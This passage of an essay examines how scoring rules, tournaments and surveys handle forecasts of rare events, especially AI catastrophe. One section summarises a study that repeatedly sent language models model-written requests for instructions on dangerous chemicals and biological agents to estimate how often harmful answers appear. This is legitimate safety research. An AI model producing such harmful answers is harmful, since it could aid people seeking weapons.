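The training method can also undo a proper score's incentive for honesty. Ye and colleagues have the model make 16 forecasts for each question and reinforce the ones that score better than the group's average. A common version of this method divides each score's difference from the average by the spread of the group's scores. Ye and colleagues prove that with large groups and fixed evidence, this division changes the probability that the model learns to report, because it reduces the weight of any outcome for which the scores are widely spread.

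The effect would be severe for rare events. If the forecasts cluster closely around 1%, their scores are about 99 times as spread out when the event happens as when it doesn't, under both the Brier score and the log score. The division would turn odds of 1 to 99 into odds of about 1 to 9,800, pushing the model from 1% towards 0.01%. The target would fall further as the model's forecasts fell. Ye and colleagues tested the division on ordinary events and found that it made forecasts too extreme under both scores, though the model remained about as good at picking the most likely outcome. They left the division out of their main training runs.

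Training on the Brier score improved AlphaBet's log score on ordinary events from 0.73 nats per forecast worse than the crowd to 0.40 worse. This is weak evidence about its forecasts of rare events. Suppose the right probability were 1% on each of 1,028 yes-or-no questions, the number of events in its training set. If the model forecast one in a million every time, its total Brier penalty would be only about 0.2 higher, on average, than if it had forecast 1%. By comparison, the penalty for a 50% forecast on a single question is 0.5. Training on the Brier score may therefore make a model good at forecasting elections, but it gives the model almost no incentive to distinguish a 1% chance of catastrophe from a one-in-a-million chance.

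## Whether track records can expose wrong credences in rare events

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that comparing two forecasters' track records wouldn't settle whose estimate of a rare risk is better. If one forecaster gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it one in a million, the first might have the better record because she is slightly better at everyday questions, even if she overestimates every rare risk ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor think no score penalizes that mistake enough for anyone to notice it.

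### Two forecasters who disagree only below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor's main support is a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G answer questions whose true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1. F reports every true probability. G also knows them but never reports less than 1%. F is the better forecaster by construction, but Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each forecaster must make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before F has a 95% chance of the better log score, and on the order of a trillion for the Brier score.

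Their argument works for any small floor ε, which is 0.01 here:

- F and G behave differently on only a fraction ε of the questions, those with a true probability below ε.
- On those questions, G's regret is on the order of ε under the log score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all questions, it is on the order of ε² and ε³.
- Luck makes individual scores vary, with a variance of about 0.1 under either score. The average of N scores therefore has a typical error of √(0.1/N).
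- This error has to be much smaller than G's average regret, so N must be on the order of 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

The argument leaves out constants. With them, the numbers rise to about two billion and two trillion.

However, these numbers depend on F and G forecasting different events. F might get many questions near 50%, where even a perfect forecaster expects to lose 0.69 nats, while G gets easier ones. This kind of luck affects the scores far more than the small loss from G's floor. A sensible organiser would give them the same questions and compare their scores on each one. On 99% of the questions they report the same number, so their scores are identical whatever happens.

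On a question with a true probability below ε, F's expected lead is G's regret for reporting ε instead of the true probability. Averaged over all questions, this is about ε²/4, or 0.000025 nats for ε = 0.01. The variance of the difference between their scores is also about ε²/4, compared with ½ if F and G were scored on unrelated questions. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead after N questions, the expected total lead, Nε²/4, must be 1.645 times its standard deviation, √(Nε²/4). This requires N = 10.8/ε², or about 108,000 questions. Only about 1,100 of them have true probabilities below 1%, and the rest don't affect the lead.

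| Comparison of F and G | Forecasts needed, log score | Forecasts needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different events, with constants | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same events | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Same events, counting only those below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The figures in the last two rows are rough because they use a normal approximation for the total difference, even though only about five of the 1,100 unlikely events would happen. But they are about a thousand times smaller than the original figures for the log score and about ten million times smaller for the Brier score.

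The Brier score needs slightly fewer questions, even though it penalizes G much less, because luck also changes the Brier difference much less and F and G agree about everything else. If G were even slightly better at forecasting elections, that advantage could easily hide the penalty for her floor in a total Brier score. The organiser could avoid this by comparing them only on questions where at least one of them gave a probability of 1% or less.

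### What three hundred non-events can show

When the true probabilities are close to zero, the organiser needs fewer than 1,100 questions. About 300 non-events favour a forecast of one in a million over a forecast of 1% by 20 to 1, as in the earlier comparison. Exposing a forecaster who never goes below 0.1% would take about 3,000 non-events, and exposing one who never goes below 0.01% would take about 30,000.

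Someone who gives 1% to every far-fetched event will soon have a visibly bad record if she forecasts many such events, as people who work on earthquakes or insurance do. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that a habit of overestimating tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong.

For AI catastrophe, though, the 300 non-events are hard to find. A question about whether a catastrophe will happen this year resolves once a year, so it would take about 300 uneventful years to favour a probability near zero over 1% a year by 20 to 1. Asking every day wouldn't help, because a chance of 1% a year is about 0.0028% a day, and reaching 20 to 1 would then take about 109,000 uneventful days, or the same 300 years.

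The organiser could instead ask about 300 different unlikely events, such as coups, bank failures and asteroid impacts. This would test a forecaster's habits with small probabilities but not her knowledge of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe her, because skill at forecasting elections is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting alien landings.

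A forecaster's record on other rare events gives some evidence about her credence in an AI catastrophe. If she said 1% on 300 unrelated questions and none of the events happened, we would have good reason to suspect that she also says 1% for an AI catastrophe out of habit. We would still not know whether to replace it with one in 200 or one in a million.

They are more optimistic about forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on capability tests, because those questions resolve and past skill at them is evidence of future skill. But most milestones aren't rare events. A forecaster could predict AI progress accurately for ten years and still assign a probability that is wrong by a factor of a thousand to AI killing a large share of humanity.

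### Short records favour the lowest forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor also describe the evaluation of forecasters as extremely sensitive to underestimates of rare events, because one unexpected event can greatly worsen a log score. But the score is this sensitive only once such an event has happened. Suppose the right probability is 1% on each of 30 unrelated questions. There is a 74% chance that none of the events happens, and in that case a forecaster who said one in a million every time scores 0.30 nats better in total than one who correctly said 1%.

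Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, found the same problem in simulations. They drew samples of 100 numbers from a distribution in which extreme values are fairly common, and compared two forecasts that both gave extreme values too little probability. They used proper scores that give weight only to outcomes above a chosen threshold. As they raised the threshold, more samples contained nothing above it, and in those samples the worse forecast, which gave extreme values even less probability, scored better.

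Earthquake forecasters routinely have to work with such records. They divide a region into many small cells and estimate each cell's chance of an earthquake, which is usually far below 1%. In *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) calculated how often data from 10,000 such cells would distinguish a forecast of 0.1% from one a third as high. They judged one forecast better only if a 95% confidence interval for the expected difference in scores excluded zero.

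| Right probability | Score | Right forecast wins | No winner | Wrong forecast wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Log | 30% | 70% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | Brier | 21% | 79% | 0.05% |
| 0.033% | Log | 15% | 85% | under 0.01% |
| 0.033% | Brier | 15% | 85% | under 0.01% |

So 10,000 questions usually fail to settle a threefold disagreement. The test is demanding because it allows for both forecasts being wrong. If we knew that one of the two was right, the expected evidence from the same cells would be about 75 to 1 when 0.1% is right and about 20 to 1 when the lower forecast is right. Lerch and colleagues note that the best test in this simpler case is the likelihood ratio test, which compares total log scores. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 that no other test with the same rate of false alarms detects the truth more often.

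Some earthquake researchers have ranked forecasts with the parimutuel gambling score, which can favor probabilities that are too low. Forecasters in effect bet against each other. If the average forecast is m, a forecaster who reports q wins q/m − 1 if the event happens and (1 − q)/(1 − m) − 1 if it doesn't. Serafini and colleagues prove that this score is improper with three or more forecasters. If m is higher than the right probability, and there are too many forecasters for one of them to change m much, reporting 0 gives the highest expected score.

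The score is proper with exactly two forecasters, but it can mislead when researchers use it to compare each forecast with a standard model. In one example, the correct probability was 0.1% and the standard model gave 0.5%. Over 10,000 cells, a forecast that was three times too low beat the correct one 33% of the time, and the correct one almost never won. Ranking AI forecasters by how they do against an alarmist crowd would introduce the same bias.

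### Judging only the disasters that happened

People rarely check forecasts of disasters until one happens. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, prosecutors put a group of seismologists on trial for failing to warn the public. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, but Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. According to Serafini and colleagues, in the days before the earthquake the estimated chance of a large one in the area was around 0.1%. One earthquake doesn't show that this estimate was wrong, since a large earthquake will follow about one in a thousand correct forecasts of 0.1%.

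Lerch and colleagues call the resulting problem the forecaster's dilemma. If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, forecasters do best by predicting a catastrophe every time. In the simplest demonstration, three forecasters predict a number that varies around zero. The first has useful information about each case and uses it correctly. The second knows only how the number varies in general. The third, called the extremist, has the same information as the first but always adds 2.5 to the prediction, which is a very large error.

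| Forecaster | Average log penalty, all cases | Average log penalty, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Uninformed | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

Over all cases the extremist is by far the worst. If we look only at the highest outcomes, the extremist comes first.

The same thing happened with real economic forecasts for the United States from 1985 to 2011. A flexible model, which let the behaviour of the economy change over time, forecast the next quarter's growth better than a simple one, with an average log penalty of 0.83 against 1.04. But in the weakest tenth or so of quarters for growth, the flexible model did worse, with a penalty of 2.02 against 1.63. Someone who judged the models only on those quarters would have chosen the one that was worse overall.

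A short calculation shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose a forecaster's credence in a disaster is p. She expects people to check her forecast with probability a if the disaster happens and b if it doesn't. Her expected log score is then

a p ln q + b (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

and her best report is

q = ap / (ap + b(1 − p)).

If people always check forecasts after a disaster but only a tenth of the time otherwise, a forecaster with a credence of 1% gets her best expected score by reporting 9.2%. If they never check when nothing happens, her best report is 100%. The best report is the same under every strictly proper score, because unequal checking affects her expected score in the same way as a change in the probabilities.

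Even honest forecasters look bad when reviewers check only the cases where the event occurred. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. If the manager reviews only the days when this happened, the demand forecasts will seem too low, even if they were right on average over the whole year.

The remedy is to count every case, which Lerch and colleagues recommend even for people who care mainly about extremes. Grouping cases by what happened can rank forecasters wrongly, but grouping them by what the forecaster predicted is safe. If she is honest and accurate, the event will happen in about 1% of the cases where she said 1%. Lerch and colleagues also describe proper scores that emphasize extreme outcomes without ignoring ordinary ones. One of these scores a forecaster on her exact prediction when an extreme event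 occurs, and otherwise on the probability she gave to no extreme event. It restored the correct ranking of the three forecasters, but in most of the simulations such scores were no better than the plain log score at detecting the better forecast.

If an AI accident killed thousands of people, many of those who had predicted it would also have predicted several disasters that never happened. News coverage would probably mention only the correct prediction, and it would be very tempting to judge their track records by that alone.

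### Tail calibration

Besides answering yes-or-no questions, a forecaster can predict a quantity, such as next year's deaths from AI accidents, by giving a probability to every possible number. If such forecasts are calibrated, the outcome falls below the forecast's median half the time and above its 90th percentile a tenth of the time. Forecasts can pass this test and still be badly wrong about extremes, because extremes make up a very small part of the record.

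*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate check for extreme outcomes. It compares the forecasts with how often outcomes exceed a high threshold and with how far they exceed it when they do. A forecaster passes only if both continue to match the forecasts as the threshold rises towards the most extreme possible outcome. Someone who predicted ten times too many AI accidents of every size above 1,000 deaths would be right about how the sizes of those accidents are distributed, so only the first comparison would detect the exaggeration.

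The study tested this on 81,548 one-day forecasts of rain and snow from 112 weather stations in central Europe. It compared two corrections of a weather model's output, which assumed differently shaped distributions. Their average scores differed by only about 1%, but the version with the better score gave heavy rain much too low a probability. The other was far more reliable above 10 and 15 millimetres, though statistical tests still found some errors in it. A user who chose by average score would have picked the version that was worse at warning of floods. The uncorrected model was the clearest case of the problem of zeros, because it produced 51 possible outcomes for each day and gave no probability to anything above the highest.

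Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that no scoring function can reliably catch such mistakes. Suppose we take a correct forecast and mix in a small share λ of another distribution that gives much more probability to extreme values. Far enough out, most of the mixture's probability comes from the added distribution, so the forecast is badly wrong about the most extreme outcomes. Yet under any proper score, its expected score approaches that of the correct forecast as λ shrinks. The mixture gives every outcome at least 1 − λ times its correct probability, so its log-score regret can't exceed −ln(1 − λ), which is about a millionth of a nat when λ is one in a million. Allen and colleagues show that using several scores at once doesn't solve the problem.

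The theorem is less of a problem for a fixed yes-or-no question, such as whether an AI accident will kill a billion people before 2100. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the correct credence in such an event still has a better expected score than any wrong one, even if the difference is tiny. The theorem more seriously undermines the use of a good record on small accidents as evidence for a forecast of the largest ones.

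With enough data, forecasters can at least correct errors in the tail. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) adds a penalty for such errors to the score used in training. Its weather station data included about 400 observations above the 99.5th percentile. AI accidents are too rare and too varied to provide comparable data, except in one area.

### Counting the rare failures of language models

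A developer can ask a language model the same dangerous question thousands of times and count how often it gives a harmful answer. Developers can therefore measure the probabilities of some AI failures, even when they are far below 1%, and test forecasts of them.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is about predicting failures that appear only after release, when a model answers many more requests than its developers could test. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one. A test with 1,000 such requests would have about a 1% chance of finding a harmful answer.

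They therefore estimate a probability of harm for each request, which is informative even when every answer in the test was harmless. Let Q(n) be the probability of harm that only one request in n reaches. Their method assumes that −ln Q(n) is a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. They estimate this factor from the ten riskiest requests in a small test and extrapolate to larger n.

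Suppose −ln Q is 10 for the riskiest request in a hundred, a probability of about one in 22,000, and 7 for the riskiest in a thousand, or about one in 1,100. The second value is 0.7 times the first. Applying the same factor again gives a forecast of 4.9 for the riskiest request in 10,000, or about 0.7%, and 3.4 for the riskiest in 100,000, or about 3%. The developer has predicted a substantial risk without having seen a request that dangerous.

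Jones and colleagues had a language model write requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They tested four versions of Anthropic's Claude models from 2024, using between 100 and 1,000 requests to predict how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the requests, rather than just the riskiest, was off by 2.4 powers of ten. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one. Forecasts for 90,000 requests based on 900 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

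The forecasts were off by a factor of 50 on average, but they concerned requests up to several hundred times rarer than any in the test set, and they could be checked against the truth. No forecast of extinction has been checked this way. Earlier, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a model would produce one particular token, a word or part of a word, when given artificial prompts. Jones and colleagues extended the idea to whole kinds of behaviour.

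Their method assumes that the requests after release resemble those in the test, but real attackers change their approach when one fails. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less computation than estimating the chance of a useful set of instructions. A harmful answer is also only one step towards a catastrophe. Someone would still have to obtain the materials, make the weapon and use it, and repeated sampling from a model can't measure those steps. These results are still more useful than most evidence about AI catastrophe, because a forecaster could use them to improve one factor in a long calculation.

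### If nobody is left to pay the score

Human extinction is the forecaster's dilemma in reverse, because people can check the forecast only if the event doesn't happen. In the formula for the best report, a is zero, so the best report is also zero. To see this directly, suppose a forecaster with a credence p receives her log score if humanity survives and nothing otherwise. Her expected score is

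(1 − p) ln(1 − q),

which is highest at q = 0. With a credence of 1%, she gains about 0.01 nats by claiming that extinction is impossible. This is the incentive behind the half-joke among Metaculus users about always entering the lowest number. Choosing the Brier score instead would make no difference.

A catastrophe that kills a large share of humanity but not everyone is an intermediate case. If the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody would still tally the scores afterwards, her best report for a credence of 1% is about 0.5%. If she thinks that chance is 10%, her best report is about 0.1%. An organiser who knew what chance she assigned could work out her credence from her report, but only if that chance was above zero.

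Extinction also distorts the record that other people see, because nobody would be left to record a "yes". A forecaster who always assigns zero probability to extinction will therefore have a perfect record on extinction questions whenever anyone checks it.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Organisers can reward forecasters before the outcome is known by using reciprocal scoring, which rewards them for predicting what other forecasters will say. The others' answers are available as soon as they submit them, so organisers can pay forecasters without waiting for the outcome, even on questions about 2100 or human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor report that researchers tested the method on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, and that its forecasts were as good as those from ordinary scoring. Organisers have since used it in a large tournament on existential risks.

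The idea is that forecasters who can't talk to each other need something to coordinate on, and the truth is the natural choice. If everyone else is trying hard to find the right probability, the best way to predict their answers is to do the same. As Narayanan and Kapoor describe it, this defence assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no better way of guessing the others' answers.

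Extra effort can uncover little evidence about AI catastrophe, so a forecaster who works for a month may end up no closer to the right probability than one who works for an hour. Once a tournament has published its results, forecasters in the next one can simply start from the old median and adjust it slightly for recent news. If they did, forecasts would move closer together over the years without becoming more accurate.

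The rewards have a serious weakness, because forecasters can earn just as much by agreeing on a wrong number as by agreeing on the right one. If they all expect each other to say 1%, each does best by saying 1%, and the same would be true of 10% or one in a million. In the Covid-19 tests, the researchers could check the group's answers against other forecasts, but there is no such check for an extinction question. A successful test on questions with plenty of evidence is also only weak support for using the method on a question with very little.

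Under reciprocal scoring, the organiser must again choose between a quadratic and a logarithmic score. If the group's median is 1% and a forecaster says one in a million, she loses almost nothing if the organiser squares the difference between the two probabilities, but a lot if the organiser compares their logarithms. With either score, a catastrophe would no longer affect her result.

Reciprocal scoring removes the incentive to report zero, unless forecasters expect the others to report zero. But it creates an incentive to ignore private evidence. If a forecaster has seen an alarming safety test that nobody else knows about, her credence might reasonably rise from 1% to 5%. The others will still report about 1%, so she can expect to score best by reporting about 1% too.

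## What forecasts of AI catastrophe show

The existential-risk tournament that used reciprocal scoring took place in 2022. People still quote its forecasts of AI catastrophe, and some of its questions about AI progress now have answers.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the 169 participants. About half were experts on particular dangers, such as AI or nuclear war, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods.

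*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that participants worked through four stages over four months. The organisers rewarded them both for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that team competition and cash prizes would lead the superforecasters and domain experts to converge, but the two groups still disagreed on most risks.

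The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. These were the median forecasts for AI:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

Dividing the second row by the first shows roughly how likely each group thought an AI catastrophe would be to kill nearly everyone. The results are close, at 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts, so the groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity at all.

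Forecasts varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, seven of about 163 people seem to have given AI extinction a probability of exactly 0, and six of them were superforecasters. Some may have rounded down a tiny number. Under an uncapped log score, each would have received an infinite penalty if extinction happened, and would have scored only 0.0038 nats better than a colleague who said 0.38% if it didn't.

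Four months of argument barely changed either group's views. The organisers suspected that participants had looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The concerned participants, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds.

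### What the disagreement is worth in nats

If AI hasn't caused extinction by 2100, the experts' forecast of 3% will score 0.027 nats worse than the superforecasters' forecast of 0.38%. That is the same as the difference between forecasting 50% and 51.4% on one routine question when the answer turns out to be yes. If AI does cause extinction, no one will be left to score the forecasts, but the superforecasters' score would be 2.07 nats worse than the experts'.

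| Outcome by 2100 | Experts' extra penalty if it doesn't happen (nats) | Superforecasters' extra penalty if it happens (nats) | Equally good at |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 0.106 | 1.73 | 5.8% (one in 17) |
| AI extinction | 0.027 | 2.07 | 1.3% (one in 79) |

Survival to 2100 would therefore be almost no evidence about which group was right. Someone who trusted both groups equally in 2022 should, if humanity survives to 2100, put 50.7% of their trust in the superforecasters and 49.3% in the experts.

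Under an ordinary log score, a superforecaster with a credence of 0.38% who reported the experts' 3% instead would expect to lose only 0.019 nats.

### Newer surveys

The institute now runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked about a catastrophe of the same size as the tournament's, directly caused by AI. Panelists answered separately for a world where AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 and for one where it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

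| AI catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI.

To combine the two columns into one credence, we would need to know how probable each kind of progress is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes an earlier round in which experts predicted that 23% of panelists would later say the rapid scenario had come closest to the truth, and that 28% would say the slow one had. These figures are not probabilities of the scenarios themselves, since a person certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out that it had presented the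 figures as ordinary probabilities.

Whatever the weights, the panel is no more alarmed than the tournament's AI experts, because 2% and 10% are both below 12%. But the two groups contain different people, so this doesn't show that experts have become less alarmed.

A much larger survey seems to show the opposite. In 2023, the organisation AI Impacts asked published AI researchers how likely future progress in AI was to lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers. AI Impacts repeated the question in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%.

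Opinion changed less than the doubling suggests. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few people change their minds. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording. In the 2024 survey, 51% did. The mean moved by about an eighth, and it is the better guide for a reader who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right.

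These answers aren't directly comparable to the tournament's either, because the question has no deadline and includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. AI Impacts emailed researchers at 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. If the people who didn't reply would have averaged 1%, the mean for everyone invited would be about 2.7%. There is no evidence that they would have, but a response rate of 10% doesn't rule it out. The organisers also thought the survey probably underrepresented researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

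People who have chosen to spend time on AI risk give much higher probabilities. Among 59 attendees at a meeting of existential-risk specialists in February 2026, the median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. At a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's median answer before the speakers began was between 40% and 60%.

Estimates from well-known individuals add little to this. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, gives extinction from AI within a decade more than a 10% chance. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on a series of video interviews, says that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half. Neel Nanda said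 at least 10%, a number he himself found absurdly high. The group that filmed the interviews found people through its own contacts and admits that those with something to say were more likely to agree to take part.

The most recent figure comes from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. These answers should not be counted as 241 more opinions, because the models were probably trained on the surveys and, according to the study, are likely to be repeating their results.

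Some surveys measure respondents' worry about AI but not the probability they assign to catastrophe. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could reasonably hold that view whether their credence in catastrophe was 1% or 50%.

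### From 2% to one in 30 million

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. The graduates' median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to the experts' 6% and 3%.

The organisers then asked people from the same sample in a different way. They first showed them ten examples of probabilities, including

- 1 in 2 that a fair coin lands tails,
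- 1 in 300,000 that lightning will kill a given person at some point in their life,
- 1 in 10 million that a random newborn will become president of the United States.

Participants then estimated the chance of each risk by filling in X in "1-in-X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI estimate is 600,000 times lower than 2%. At that probability, extinction caused by AI would be a third as likely as a random baby becoming president.

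If AI caused extinction, the logarithmic loss would be 3.9 nats for the answer in percentages and 17.2 nats for the answer in odds. But I think no choice of scoring rule can establish which answer is the public's credence.

Under the first answer to our problem, a forecaster should report the credence she holds, but many people may not hold one definite enough to report. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is "possible, but very unlikely" has to turn that feeling into a number, and the number they give depends mostly on the format of the question.

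The experiment changed two things at once, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from asking for odds and how much from the examples. Several of the examples were extremely rare events, which may have pulled the answers down, just as a scale from 0 to 100 may pull them up. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested separating the effects by giving the same rare examples as percentages, or by asking for odds after common examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

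Research on how people read numbers gives some support to the idea that format affects their answers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that a 5% chance generally seems less risky to people than "1 in 20". Someone expressing a given level of worry would therefore choose a smaller probability when answering in odds. This fits the direction of the result, but the difference in how 5% and 1 in 20 feel is far smaller than a factor of 600,000.

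The tournament's experts and superforecasters were not given the odds version. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected it to affect them less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be enormous. If odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, their medians for extinction from AI would be about one in 263,000 and one in 333,000, and the well-known disagreement between the two groups would almost disappear.

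People may also ignore a small risk until someone asks about it, and then overstate it. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), an essay on risk communication, claims that people exaggerate unlikely disasters that outrage them and dismiss those that don't, though this is a practitioner's judgement rather than an experimental result. Polls of Americans are at least consistent with this pattern. When asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, respondents gave a median answer of about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. When asked instead to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, only about 17% picked AI. The two polls don't contradict each other, because a person can give AI a 15% chance and still think three other causes are more likely.

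Experts' answers depend on wording too. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, they gave 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility that the surveys overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

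### AI progress beat the forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four concerned AI's performance on hard tests. Three of these were about MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

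The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. The penalties below are calculated as if each probability were a forecast on a yes-or-no question.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Superforecasters' penalty (nats) | Experts' penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.38 | 1.54 |
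| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 2.63 | 1.39 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.60 | 0.83 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.77 | 2.45 |
| Total | | | 10.38 | 6.21 |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters lost 4.17 nats more than the experts. This is about 156 times what they will gain over the experts if AI hasn't caused extinction by 2100.

The four questions aren't independent, because faster progress in language models raised the scores on all of them. A difference of 4.17 nats would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if the questions were independent. If we count them as one question, the evidence favours the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, depending on which question we keep.

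The experts' advantage also disappears across the full set of resolved questions, including those outside AI, on which experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts were also further off about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. They predicted 0.60 million tonnes a year and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps the experts understood AI better, or perhaps experts in general expect too much of the technology they study, and the AI experts happened to study one that advanced quickly.

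Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that some forecasters expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, to reach about 90% by the end of 2025, but it reached about 80%. OpenAI later found faulty tests in many of the problems that models kept failing, so flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the shortfall.

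Superforecasters seem to have changed their minds about the speed of progress. In 2022 they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%. By spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected such AI in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, assuming it arrives this century (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). The 2022 question will still be a useful test. If Bostrom says yes by 2030, the 2022 superforecasters will lose 2.20 nats more than the experts, and if he doesn't, the experts will lose 0.084 nats more.

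### Does underestimating progress mean underestimating catastrophe?

An AI system can't kill a large share of humanity unless it is very capable, so someone who expects capable systems later than they arrive will probably underestimate the chance of a catastrophe before any given date. In the LEAP forecasts, which give an idea of the size of this effect, assuming rapid rather than slow progress multiplies the median expert's estimate of the risk by about 12 for 2030 but only by 5 for 2100.

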